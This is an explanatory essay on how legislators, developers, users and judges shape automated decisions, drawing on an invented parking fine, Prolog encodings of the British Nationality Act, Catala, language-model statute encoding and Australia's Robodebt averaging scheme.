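# The roles of developers, users, legislators and judges in automated and institutional decisions

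## What the loop is and who stands in it

A decision system is the combination of rules, people and software that turns facts about a case into an outcome, such as a fine, a pension, a refused visa or a prison term. Public bodies ran such systems long before they had computers. A legislature passed a rule, officials applied it to individual cases, and courts heard complaints. Software now does much of what those officials did, which brings in new participants. Developers design, program or train the software. Users, such as caseworkers, drivers or judges reading risk scores, operate it or rely on its output. The affected person, the one the decision is about, is often neither a developer nor a user.

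The word "loop" comes from control engineering, where a controller measures the effect of its last action and adjusts the next one. A human in the loop is someone who must act, or can still step in, before a decision takes effect. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes this position from "on the loop" (a supervisor who intervenes only when necessary), "out of the loop" (a system that runs without human input) and "in command" (people who decide at a high level what the system does). These labels describe where people stand relative to the machine. But a decision about a citizen also depends on people who may never see the machine, such as a councillor or an appeal judge, and sometimes only they can correct a wrong result. So it helps to define the loop more broadly, to run from the making of a rule to its amendment.

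### One parking fine, seven steps

Take an invented town. Its council adopts a by-law: between eight in the morning and six in the evening nobody may leave a vehicle in a loading bay "except while loading", on pain of a 60-euro fine. A florist stops in the bay at ten past nine, carries two boxes of flowers into a hotel, waits for a signature and drives off fourteen minutes after she arrived. If the town employs only clerks, the steps and the people run like this:

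1. Making the rule: the elected councillors vote on the by-law.
2. Encoding it: strictly, encoding means translating a legal text into rules that a computer can execute. The paper counterpart is a handbook in which the head of the parking office tells wardens what loading looks like.
3. Supplying the facts: a warden notes the number plate and the time, and perhaps sees the florist with her boxes.
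4. Approving the result: the warden decides whether to write a ticket, and a clerk signs the notice before posting it.
5. Hearing an appeal: the florist objects, and an appeals officer, or after that a judge, can cancel this one fine.
6. Quashing a faulty procedure: if the handbook misstates the by-law, a judge can set it aside as legally invalid, which puts every fine that rested on it in doubt.
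7. Amending the rule: the councillors, having heard enough from florists, change the by-law.

The warden has discretion, the legal power to choose between outcomes in a particular case. She can walk on because she sees the flowers, or because she likes the florist. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the old Dutch student-grants office, where a department head once watched an applicant arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. The office also decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

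Now the town installs cameras. The by-law stays the same, but a developer at the contractor has to turn "while loading" into a test a computer can apply. She chooses a limit of ten minutes, which nobody voted on. The camera records the florist's plate and her stay of fourteen minutes, but the system has no field to record her boxes of flowers. The software issues a fine because she stayed longer than ten minutes. A clerk may click "confirm" on four hundred such fines in a morning, or they may go out without anyone confirming them. If the florist appeals, the appeals officer is the first person to consider what she was doing in the bay, but can cancel the fine only if the system allows it. A judge may then find that the ten-minute limit has no basis in the by-law and quash the procedure. Somebody then has to change the code and trace the other drivers. If the councillors write a time limit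 into the by-law, the developer has to encode that limit too.

The Netherlands made much the same change in 1990. Until then, as Bovens and Zouridis recount, a speeding driver met a police officer who might settle for a reprimand, then a public prosecutor who could lower the penalty or drop the case, then a judge. Under the new system, a camera photographed the plate, police staff entered the data, and a central collection agency's computers turned the files into fines with no further human action. No official looked at the case unless the driver appealed to the prosecutor. Before 1990, a driver who could show that a traffic sign had been missing might get a reduction; afterwards, the prosecutor had no power to give one. Automation was only part of the cause, because the legislature moved traffic offences out of criminal law, with its individual judgment, into administrative law, with fixed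 penalties, at the same time as the agencies automated.

Bovens and Zouridis conclude that discretion moved from front-line officials (the political scientist Michael Lipsky's "street-level bureaucrats") to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts. The officials first became people who typed data into forms, and then largely disappeared from routine cases. The designers and their colleagues now decide, once for everybody, what a vague term covers or which circumstances matter. In the student-finance system, the designers encoded a reading of the travel-expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. The evidence comes from two Dutch agencies with very large caseloads and if-then rules, and Bovens and Zouridis make no claim about teachers, nurses or police on patrol. Their argument holds up well for agencies of this kind, where the developer's ten-minute decision is a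 policy choice that no voter or councillor knows she made.

### Where the knowledge comes from

Rule-based software works on explicit knowledge, meaning knowledge that someone has stated. In the town's system, this knowledge consists of a rule (if a vehicle stands in a loading bay between eight and six for more than ten minutes, then its keeper owes 60 euros) and a set of facts (bay 12, ten past nine, fourteen minutes). The conclusion follows logically from the two. But as Sileno (2024) points out in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, a logically valid conclusion can still be wrong in practice. The system may lack relevant facts or rules, or the formal version may not match the legal text. More computation can't settle whether either has happened, because both depend on what people chose to put in.

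Suppose the town replaces the ten-minute rule with a learned model that classifies video clips as "loading" or "parked". Developers gather several thousand clips, annotators label each one, and a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match the labels closely enough. Nobody writes down what loading is. *The Role of Normware in Trustworthy and Explainable AI* (Sileno, Boer and van Engers, 2018) uses the term "oracle" for whatever supplies the desired answers during training, and notes that training assumes the oracle is right. In the town, the oracle is an annotator who decides, in a few seconds per clip, whether a woman with one bouquet is loading.

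People supply the knowledge in both designs, and similar questions apply to each. For the model, these include whether the clips resemble the streets where the town will use it, and whether the reasoning behind the labels still holds after the council has amended the by-law. But an outsider can find the standard more easily in a written rule. A judge can read "ten minutes" in the rule and ask where it came from, while the equivalent in the trained model is spread across its parameters and a few thousand forgotten labelling decisions.

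The types of failure also differ. Sileno and colleagues distinguish implementation faults from design faults. Implementation faults are bugs, such as a camera clock that is an hour out after the switch to summer time. Design faults arise when the designers never considered a situation, such as a driver who has unloaded and is waiting for a signature. Formal checking can prevent many bugs if someone has correctly specified what to check for. Design faults will always occur because no model covers everything that can happen on the street, and they usually come to light because an affected person complains. Appeals therefore help find design faults, in addition to their legal function.

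### Hildebrandt and Sileno on code as law

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt thinks the problem with the ten-minute rule is more serious than a misread by-law. She writes about "code-driven law", which means legal norms or policies written as computer code. In *Code-Driven Law*, Hildebrandt (2020) argues that whoever writes such code makes a rule, interprets it and applies it all at once, which merges work that legislatures, public agencies and judges otherwise do separately.

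The argument starts from the ambiguity of words like "reasonable" or "while loading". People can challenge any application of them, and under the rule of law an independent court settles the dispute and must give reasons. Code cannot run on an ambiguous term, so the programmer must first choose an interpretation. If the code then executes itself, that choice also decides how the rule applies to every future van, including vans in situations nobody foresaw. The programmer can add only the exceptions she thinks of. Training a model still involves interpretation, but on Hildebrandt's account the power to interpret then lies with those who choose which features of a case the system will register. The people who label the data may upset that choice through their own misunderstandings.

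She holds that people can still challenge a system's output in court as long as the system is subject to the rule of law. She insists on an effective right of appeal, a meaningful explanation of the system's logic, and a legal justification from whoever uses it. But she worries that rigid code may lead to a surge of litigation, and that a legislature that wanted cheap decisions may then restrict the right to challenge them.

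Sileno accepts much of this as a description of present technology but treats the merging as a gap that engineers could fill. He argues that designers should expect things to go wrong at every level rather than assume that a system is correct by default. They would then build in "intervention points", where people with the proper authority can appeal against a single result, or quash or overrule the process that generated it, with the ruling fed back into the system. In the invented town, an appeal would automatically suspend the florist's fine. A judgment against the ten-minute limit would switch that rule off, flag every fine based on it, and block new ones until somebody with authority supplied a lawful replacement. Sileno coins the word "normware" for the layer of a computational system that contains such directives, as distinct from its hardware and software. He treats all of this as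 a problem of governance, meaning who may do what to the system, when, and for what purpose.

Sileno calls his contribution primarily conceptual, and the paper presents an architecture but no working example. It also leaves part of Hildebrandt's objection unanswered. She asks what happens when people can appeal only in terms the system can process, and an intervention point with three tick-boxes, none of them about signatures, would not help the florist. The Dutch travel-expenses ruling counts against Hildebrandt, because there a court separated interpretation from application after designers had merged them. That suggests the merging depends less on code than on whether someone outside the system keeps the power to overrule it, and whether anybody has planned for them to use it. Boer and Sileno argue more generally, in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, that the design of a system that acts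 on people also distributes access to knowledge, practical powers, duties, burdens of proof and opportunities to contest. If the town deletes its video after a week, for example, the florist will have to prove that she was loading.

### Approving, supervising, reviewing

"Human in the loop" can refer to quite different arrangements, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the person does nothing. If a clerk must approve each fine, no fine is issued until she acts. If a supervisor monitors the fines and can stop them, they are issued unless she intervenes. If an auditor or appeals officer reviews a fine after it is issued, she can only reverse it or prevent later ones. Only the clerk and the supervisor are in a position to override the software, which means replacing its result with their own decision before it takes effect.

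*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) arranges oversight in layers that partly match these. In the real-time layer, people halt, change or override single outputs. In the systemic layer, developers and others look at patterns across many cases and retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, officers enforce regulations and contracts. The town could use all of them, since a clerk looking at one fine would not notice that florists get eight times as many as plumbers. Gaube and colleagues say overseers at every layer need enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough control to do something about it. Without these, an organisation creates an illusion of human control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but unable to. The clerk with four hundred confirmations and no cancel button is in that position. Whether her click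 makes the decision a human one in law is a separate question.

Legislators often require a human in the loop without specifying the person's role. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) sorts the possible roles by purpose. The most familiar are corrective: catching errors (the camera misread a plate), adjusting to a situation the rule did not anticipate (the signature), and countering bias. A person may also provide resilience by taking over when the system breaks down. The justificatory role is to supply reasons that make a decision acceptable. The dignitary role is to treat the affected person with respect, so that a florist who loses her appeal has at least put her case to somebody who listened. The accountability role can amount to having a person there to bear the liability.

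These purposes conflict. A sympathetic officer without authority over the result can treat people with dignity but cannot correct errors. A clerk who confirms a fine every twenty seconds is useless for catching errors but can still be blamed for them. *Humans in the Loop* therefore advises policymakers to regulate the whole human-in-the-loop system, because carelessly adding a person does not resolve these conflicts.

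### Who is responsible, and in what sense

"Responsible" has at least four senses, and a different party can be responsible for the same fine in each. The clerk has the task of confirming the fine. The head of the parking office has to explain it to the council or a judge. The town is legally liable and must repay the money if the fine was unlawful. The florist first bears the loss of 60 euros and a morning's work, and taxpayers bear the cost later. The developer who chose ten minutes may be responsible only in the first sense, because she had the task of encoding the by-law.

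Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for a harm only if they contributed to causing it and understood enough about what was going on. Three concepts from the literature on automation describe how these conditions can fail or how observers can ignore them.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead a person to doubt it. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson on Dutch officials who used expert systems, programs that apply stated rules to a case. The legal quality of decisions improved greatly when the program supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred when it covered only part, because officials relied on it for the rest as well. Bovens and Zouridis infer that an official at a screen may be a worse safeguard than either full automation or no automation. One study cited in a footnote is weak evidence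 for that, but it counts against the assumption that adding a person can only help.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. This person shields the technology and its makers from blame, as a car's crumple zone shields its passengers from the force of a crash. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each situation had six possible actions, and a support system left participants all six or only four, two or one, depending on their group. After a final round in which every action ended in a crash, participants with one option felt markedly less responsible than the others. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six, and ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ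 between groups. Participants with one option had also chosen most accurately in the earlier rounds, because the support system had always left the correct action available. So the design that prevented the most crashes also left the overseer with little to be responsible for. The participants were lay people reporting how they felt in a simulation, so the results do not settle whom a court or an employer would blame, and an employer could still blame the overseer whose name is on the log.

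A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person seems to have had the knowledge and control that blame requires. The term goes back to Andreas Matthias (2004), and Boer and Sileno connect it with trading algorithms, autonomous vehicles and drone swarms. In the florist's case, somebody in the parking office could have asked how the contractor's design defined loading, but accepted it without asking. The fine can look like a small responsibility gap if that person is overlooked, because the councillors never heard of the ten minutes, the developer had never met a florist, the clerk could not cancel the fine, and the camera worked. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws the same lesson from the study of industrial disasters, where accidents can happen even though every component works to specification, and where people inside the organisation often knew of the hazards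 in advance. The paper objects that current AI practice pushes responsibility for safety down to front-line developers and end users.

Lawmakers can also close part of such a gap by imposing liability without requiring fault. *Humans Outside the Loop* describes how contracts and existing tort rules distance the organisations that create AI products from the harm those products cause, and proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it. In the town, the contractor would then pay for the wrongful fines instead of the clerk.

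## Writing a statute as a computer program

In the invented town, nobody outside the contractor's office could see how a developer had arrived at ten minutes. In the summer of 1983, the Logic Programming Group at Imperial College London translated most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language built on formal logic. This encoding was much larger, but it is easier to inspect because the group published its rules along with its doubts and several of its false starts. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the work.

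When the group chose the Act, it was controversial because it created several new classes of citizenship. They hoped that writing out its definitions formally would help clarify the dispute. The Act was also fairly self-contained, and it had come into force only on 1 January 1983, so there was no case law yet. The group wanted to find out whether Prolog could express and apply legislation, and did not intend to produce a finished system.

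### Section 1(1), run on one baby

Section 1(1) makes a British citizen of anyone born in the United Kingdom after the Act's commencement whose father or mother is, at that moment, either a British citizen or settled in the country. In Prolog, a rule has one conclusion and any number of conditions. A fact, such as somebody's place of birth, is a rule with no conditions at all. In plain notation, a first attempt at section 1(1) takes five rules:

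```
1. P becomes a citizen on day D under section 1(1)
      if P's place of birth is the United Kingdom
      and P's date of birth is D
      and D is 1 January 1983 or later
      and P has a qualifying parent on D

2. P has a qualifying parent on D
      if Q is a parent of P
      and Q is a British citizen on D

3. P has a qualifying parent on D
      if Q is a parent of P
      and Q is settled in the United Kingdom on D

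4. Q is a parent of P if Q is P's mother

5. Q is a parent of P if Q is P's father
```

Nadia, a hypothetical baby, is born in Leeds on 12 June 1984. Her mother, Irena, is a foreign student who is not settled in Britain. Her father, Tom, is a British citizen and is not married to Irena.

A user asks whether Nadia became a citizen under section 1(1). Prolog works backwards from the conclusion, so it must establish the four conditions of rule 1 in order. No rule settles where or when she was born, so the program prompts the user for the place and then the date. It can compare the date with 1 January 1983 without help. The fourth condition leads to rule 2, which requires a parent, and Prolog uses rule 4 to look for the mother. The user names Irena and reports that she is not a citizen, so Prolog backs up and tries rule 5. The user names Tom and confirms that he is a citizen. Rule 2 now succeeds,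 and therefore so does rule 1. Without reaching rule 3, the program reports that Nadia has been British since birth.

This answer is wrong under the Act as Parliament passed it. Section 50(9), near the end, provides that a man is the "father" only of his legitimate children, whereas a woman is the mother of all of hers. Nadia therefore has no father for the purposes of section 1(1), and her mother does not qualify. The deduction from the five rules was valid and the user answered truthfully, but rule 5 used "father" in its everyday sense, and so did the user.

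An encoder can repair rule 5 by adding a condition about legitimacy. But under section 47, a child becomes legitimate if the parents marry later, so the program has to treat being a parent as something that holds on a particular date, and every rule that mentions a parent has to change. Sergot and colleagues came to the two sections in this order. Throughout the project, they encoded one provision at a time and revised earlier rules when a later provision required it. Section 1(3), for example, depends on whether a person is already a citizen by virtue of subsection (1) or (2), so the conclusions of the earlier rules had to include the subsection as well as the date. Once there were hundreds of rules, whether a change was easy to make was "largely a matter of luck".

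They concede that programmers would normally call this bad method, since a good program should follow rigorously from a correct specification. They reply that encoding a law is closer to writing the specification. A mathematician can prove theorems from axioms but has no comparable way to prove that the axioms are right, and someone encoding a statute likewise has no such way to prove that the encoding is right.

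### What Parliament, the encoder and the user each put in

Parliament set the conditions for citizenship and defined some terms, such as "settled", but left others open, including "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The encoders also left these undefined. They had the program assume that a vague condition holds and include it in the answer, so a user learns that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. Someone else then has to judge his character. The encoders similarly left discretionary decisions to officials. Section 3(4) allows the Secretary of State, in special circumstances, to treat a twelve-month limit as six years. The encoders wrote one rule for the normal case and another that applies only if the Secretary of State has decided to extend the limit.

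One student, Fariba Sadri, did most of the encoding. She translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. The complete version had roughly 500 rules. Some state facts that Parliament had no reason to mention, such as the lengths of the months or that a mother is a parent. Others fill gaps in the Act. For example, the Act does not specify when a person who qualifies under section 1(1) becomes a citizen, so the encoders assumed that it happens at birth.

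Some provisions took more reconstruction, such as a clause covering a person who would have become a citizen "but for his having died". Drafters use such phrases to avoid listing a complicated set of conditions. The encoders had to write those conditions out, with one set of rules for people alive at commencement and another for those who had died before it but otherwise met the requirements. Sergot and colleagues found it harder to work out what the drafter had intended than to handle the logic of these clauses.

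Some of the "facts" the user supplies are legal conclusions. In the article's sample consultation, the question is whether Peter, born on 3 May 1983, is a citizen. Peter's claim depends on his father William, and at one point the user must say whether William had the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971. The user types "yes". That answers a question about a different statute, and the program's unqualified result depends on it. The article acknowledges that an expert, or a separate encoding of the 1971 Act, could supply the answer instead, but nothing in the program prevents an ordinary user from guessing.

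Users of the software could type "why" to see the rule that had prompted a question, and "how" to see the chain of rules and facts that led to a conclusion. A person refused citizenship by such a program could at least find the step that led to the refusal.

### A baby whose parents nobody knows

Section 1(2) concerns newborns found abandoned in the United Kingdom. Unless the contrary is shown, the law treats such a baby as born in the country after the law took effect, to a parent who was a citizen or settled there. The baby gets citizenship because there is no evidence to the contrary, which was awkward to express in Prolog.

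Prolog's standard way of handling missing information is negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if every attempt to prove it fails. People read a railway timetable the same way when they conclude that there is no train at ten past three because none is listed. The method assumes that the list is complete, which logicians call the closed-world assumption. It works well for many exceptions in the Act. If the program cannot show that a person falls under an exception, it proceeds as if they do not.

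Now suppose that a porter finds a newborn girl at a railway station in 1984 and nobody ever traces her parents. The Act makes her a citizen unless someone shows that she was not born to a qualifying parent. A hasty encoder might use negation as failure for both of the negatives in that sentence, and the program would then run as follows:

1. It tries to show that the girl has a qualifying parent. Her parents are unknown, so it fails.
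2. From that failure it concludes that she was not born to a qualifying parent.
3. It takes this conclusion as the contrary that section 1(2) requires somebody to show.
4. It therefore does not make her a citizen.

This is the opposite of what the Act was meant to do. The mistake is in the second step, which treats missing information about her parents as proof that neither qualifies. Sergot and colleagues avoided it by defining "showing the contrary" to require that both parents have been identified and that neither qualifies. The girl is therefore British as long as either parent remains unknown. It would have taken too long to derive from the Act every way a parent might fail to qualify, so the program asks the user whether a parent does. Sergot and colleagues call this solution "not entirely satisfactory", though reasonable for most practical purposes.

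Here too, the encoder had to decide when citizenship begins. Read literally, section 1(2) treats the baby as though she met the conditions of section 1(1), which suggests citizenship from birth. But nobody knows exactly when a foundling was born, so the rules make her a citizen on the day the porter found her. The paper acknowledges that this is an approximation, though for a newborn the difference is a few days at most.

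Writing the program also revealed a gap in the Act. Suppose the police identify both parents years later, and neither was a citizen or settled. The contrary has now been shown, so the program, if run again, would no longer report that the girl is British. Sergot and colleagues found no provision for this and thought the drafters had not foreseen it. Whether someone can lose a nationality in this way is a question for Parliament or a court, but a program that simply returned a different answer would decide it without them.

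### Leith's objection

Philip Leith was completing a doctorate on law and computing while the Imperial group's project was becoming the model for legal software in Britain. His examiners told him to deal more fully with logic programming, which he had dismissed in a page or two. He published the extra work in 1986 as "Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming", which was so strident that the journal distanced itself from it. Leith (2010) revisited the argument in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*.

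Leith objects that the method assumes a statute has a core meaning which an encoder can find and write down. He argues that legislation gets its meaning from people who interpret it in a social setting, and that the if-then version is what remains after somebody has "gutted" it. Hildebrandt later made a closely related complaint, that code fixes one reading ahead of every future case. Leith supports his objection with interviews that he and John Morison conducted with barristers. One barrister who handled licensing cases said that earlier judgments had defined every word of the statute, and that clients would pay a great deal to fight over the smallest point. Another thought that the success of almost every case depended on the judge. Leith also asks readers to imagine two litigants in court, each presenting a printout from an expert system and claiming to have won.

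Marek Sergot and colleagues partly answer the criticism in their 1986 article. They stress that they did not try to simulate legal reasoning, which they call a broader and much harder problem, and that they chose this Act because it suited the narrower task of applying written rules mechanically to individual cases. They report finding less ambiguity than they expected, and having little difficulty identifying the intended reading where they did find some. They also argue that putting rules into logical form helps people notice and remove ambiguity. Robert Kowalski, who led the Imperial school, replied to the criticism in *The Guardian* in April 1987. Sergot returned to it in 2002 and, by Leith's own account, rejected most or all of it.

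Leith wrongly describes the group's if-then rules as counterfactuals. The article treats real counterfactuals as a separate difficulty, which its logic handled badly. He also quotes Kowalski's admission in 2001 that logic programming had failed to replace conventional languages, but that concerns what programmers chose to use and has little bearing on whether anyone can encode a statute faithfully. His observation that lawyers and magistrates did not want such systems has held up better as history, though agencies with large caseloads did want them, as the Dutch student-grants office shows.

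The foundling is a good test of the central charge that encoding hides interpretation. The encoders explain in the article that they chose the date of discovery over the date of birth, and they say how to reverse that choice. But a user of the program who types "how" sees the rule with that date in it and no sign that another reading was available. The charge therefore applies more to the program than to the people who wrote it. In an agency, the caseworker and the affected person usually see only the program's output.

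### Catala and the general rule with exceptions

More recent work has tried to keep the program's text close enough to the statute for a lawyer to check one against the other. In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) present a programming language for this purpose. They restrict it to what they call computational law, such as taxes, family benefits and pensions, where the law more or less defines a calculation and leaves little to judgment. This restriction excludes much of the law to which Leith's objections apply.

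Their examples suggest that existing software handles even this part of the law badly. French military pay involves 174 bonuses and supplements. The state tried three times to modernise the payroll but had to scrap the resulting system, which contractors had built with no real connection to the military statutes. Some military spouses received three cents. French income tax ran on a system designed in 1990, whose 80,000 lines of code were written in an in-house language and could be audited by only a handful of experts.

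The paper's main example is section 121 of the United States Internal Revenue Code, which covers the profit people make when they sell their home. Under the general rule in subsection (a), sellers who owned the home and used it as a main residence for at least two of the previous five years do not count the gain as income. But paragraph (b)(1) caps the exclusion at $250,000, and paragraph (b)(2) raises the cap to $500,000 for certain married couples. Under paragraph (b)(3), anyone who used the exclusion for another sale in the past two years cannot use it again. A single owner with a gain of $400,000 therefore excludes $250,000 and pays tax on the rest. A couple with the same gain who qualify for the higher cap exclude all of it, or none of it if they used the exclusion for another house eighteen months ago.

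Statutes usually state the general case first and the exceptions afterwards. Programs often test for the most specific case first and leave the general case as the default. A programmer who encodes section 121 in the usual style therefore has to break up its provisions and reorder them. This prevents a lawyer from comparing the two texts side by side, and when legislators amend a paragraph, someone has to work out which lines of code the change affects.

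Catala keeps the order of the statute by using default logic. A default has three parts, written *a : b / c*, and means that if *a* holds and *b* is consistent with everything known, then *c* follows. In section 121, *a* is the two years of ownership and use, *b* is that there has been no other excluded sale in the past two years, and *c* is the exclusion. The example of the girl at the railway station needed the same general kind of reasoning, which Prolog offered only through a workaround. Catala adds priorities between defaults, so that when the $250,000 rule and the $500,000 rule both seem to apply, the exception prevails. Each paragraph of the statute can then have its own piece of code.

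Merigoux and colleagues want lawyers and programmers to write this code together, because each lacks something the other has. A programmer may stop reading after subsection (a) or miss that one paragraph implicitly changes another. A lawyer knows what information the section depends on, such as the periods during which each spouse lived in the house, but has seldom had to list it. In Catala, the pair must declare all these inputs before writing any calculation. Lawyers also helped design the notation, and they preferred wordy keywords to the compact symbols that programmers like.

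Whoever writes the code still decides some of the law's meaning. Catala counts durations in days, and the encoder has to specify whether "two years" means 730 days, or 731 if there was a leap year. The choice might determine whether a seller who moved out close to the cutoff gets the exclusion at all. If a lawyer helps with the encoding, someone is at least likely to raise the question.

Encoding the French family benefits also led Merigoux and colleagues to a bug in the state's official implementation. This is a good argument for encoding a law a second time, since a disagreement between two programs about the same family gives somebody a reason to reread the law. They also proved, with software that checks mathematical proofs, that the core steps of Catala's compiler are correct. The compiler translates the encoder's text into a program a machine can run, and the proof shows that those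 steps preserve the text's meaning. The proof cannot show that the encoder read the statute correctly, and a verified compiler would have faithfully translated even the unlawful averaging rule of Australia's Robodebt scheme.

### Encoding before the vote

In all these projects, the encoder starts from a finished law. But in January 1984 the Imperial group showed their program to Home Office officials who had worked on drafting the Act, and the two groups discussed using such a program while a law is still in draft. The American lawyer Layman Allen had suggested this in 1957. Jersey, a self-governing island in the English Channel, has been trying it, as its Legislative Drafting Office reports in *Computer-Readable Legislation Project* (2026).

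A drafter there takes a provision and writes an if-then version in English, using words from the draft. A macro in the word processor converts this into basic code in L4, a programming language for law, and a web page turns the code into a map with a box for each condition. The drafter, or the policy officer who asked for the law, clicks on the boxes to mark conditions as met or unmet, and the map shows whether the legal effect follows. If it follows in an unintended case, they can correct the English before the legislature votes. The same person then knows both what the rule should achieve and how its logic works, which neither the town's developer nor the student at Imperial did.

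The method is deliberately simple, in that each box is either true or false and has no structure inside it. For Nadia, one box might read "father or mother is a British citizen", and a policy officer who clicked it without looking up "father" would repeat the mistake in rule 5. The public version of the tool is also unsuitable for live drafts, because they are confidential. Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office presents the tool as an aid to understanding and keeps it separate from automated decision-making, although the office is talking to officials whose computer systems already run on models of legislation. Dedicated funding for the work ended in 2025, and the office now continues it as part of its ordinary business, with help from volunteers. Some of the gains did not need software. For example, drafters now check what is meant to happen when a condition is not met or somebody breaches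 a duty.

### Language models as encoders

Encoding statutes by hand is slow, so researchers have been testing whether large language models can write the first draft. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) uses models to rewrite legal provisions as Python code that preserves the hierarchy of the rules and the references between paragraphs. Prompted models are more attractive than hand-built translation software because they can adapt to laws and jurisdictions that nobody prepared them for.

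*Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) uses a logic designed for obligations, permissions and prohibitions, in which one rule can defeat another. It tests several kinds of prompt and a setup in which one model picks out the basic statements and a second combines them into rules. It judges the output on six criteria. The first is whether the rules together cover the whole passage. The other five apply to each rule: whether the syntax is valid, the meaning correct, the type of duty or permission right, the conditions appropriate, and the names of the basic statements meaningful and reused consistently. A rule that fails one of these five counts as failing all the later ones. A computer can check the syntax, but someone who understands the provision has to supply the standard for judging meaning.

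In the same study, the models' output varied even after the researchers had fixed the settings that control randomness. An agency therefore could not treat the prompt as its record of how it had encoded a law, since running the prompt again might produce different rules. Somebody would have to approve and keep one version of the generated rules.

*From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) uses a Dutch dataset that pairs provisions of the Environment and Planning Act with executable decision models built by hand. It compares four kinds of input: the bare text of the article, the text with labels for who does what to whom, the text with a specification of the finished model's inputs and outputs, and the text with both. The specifications came from the handmade models, so in half of the conditions a person had already decided which facts the decision would depend on. In the parking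 case, the same kind of choice left the florist's boxes out of the system. A language model given such a specification does not have to do the hardest part of the interpretation.

The handmade models also raise the question of what counts as a correct draft. If a human encoder turned "while loading" into ten minutes, a language model's draft that uses the same figure will match the reference, while one that checks whether the driver was carrying anything will not. Agreement with an earlier encoding is useful evidence of consistency, but it is evidence about the law only to the extent that someone with legal authority has accepted that encoding.

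Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office considers language models unreliable on their own for working out how legislation applies to given facts. It favours what it calls an "AI sandwich", in which a chatbot handles the conversation with the user at the start and end, and a reasoning program written in L4 does the deduction in between. This moves the errors to places where people have a better chance of finding them, but somebody still has to write and check the L4 program.

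Testing an encoded statute on sample cases, the obvious way to check it, can easily miss an error. The hasty encoding of section 1(2), the provision on abandoned newborns, has no syntax errors and gives the right answer for every foundling whose parents are both known. A reviewer with a morning's worth of machine-written rules to approve could test it on a child with a British mother and then on a child of two foreign visitors, get the correct result each time, and approve it. To find the fault, she would have to think of testing a baby whose parents are unknown, which is the case Parliament wrote the provision for.

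## Robodebt, where the human check was removed

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, used software whose central rule contradicted the law it was supposed to apply. Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit depends on what they earned in each fortnight. The department instead took people's earnings over a longer period, often a whole year, and spread them evenly across the fortnights. It demanded money back from anyone whose average was too high for the benefit they had received.

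Australians know the scheme as Robodebt. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* lists its four successive official names, from "PAYG Manual Compliance Intervention" to "Check and Update Past Income". PAYG, or "pay as you go", is the tax that employers withhold from wages. The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview.

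### From a tax record to a debt

The scheme worked like this:

1. The department obtained from the Australian Taxation Office the earnings that employers had reported for each benefit recipient.
2. Software compared those figures with the earnings the recipient had declared to Centrelink.
3. If they differed, the department wrote to the recipient, who had to go online and explain.
4. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given.
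5. Wherever the average was more than a person could earn before their benefit fell, the software calculated an overpayment. The department raised a debt and could add a 10 per cent penalty.
6. To recover the money, the department cut the person's current benefit or required them to agree to repayments. People who did not respond could face debt collectors or lose their tax refund.

A simplified example with invented figures shows what averaging does. Dana earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first 13 fortnights of the financial year. She then loses her job, claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights, and truthfully declares that she is earning nothing. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above A$150 that a person earns in a fortnight. Dana earned nothing while claiming, so she was entitled to the full benefit and owes nothing.

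Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and the software calculates:

```
average earnings       26,000 / 26            = 1,000 per fortnight
alleged overpayment    (1,000 - 150) x 0.50   =   425 per fortnight
alleged debt           13 x 425               = 5,525
```

With the penalty, the department would demand A$6,077.50. The calculation would be correct for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, but it assigns half of Dana's wages to months when she had no job. It also understates her earnings from July to December, but she claimed nothing then, so this does not reduce the debt. If the employer had reported the dates she worked, the calculation would have given A$2,000 for each fortnight she worked and zero for the others, and there would have been no false debt. But employers did not have to give the tax office any period more precise than the financial year.

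Dana's year is realistic. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for the inquiry, wrote at Austaxpolicy that averaging in effect assumed stable earnings throughout the year. That assumption is unlikely to hold for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. According to the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Whiteford had warned about the error in 2017, though he thought then that officials could not possibly have made it.

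### What an officer used to do

Officials had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but they treated a mismatch as a reason to look into a case. As the Royal Commission describes it, they selected about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation. If there was none, the officer used legal powers to make the employer supply more specific pay information. The department could raise a debt only after that. Officers sometimes averaged earnings, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that the result matched their real income.

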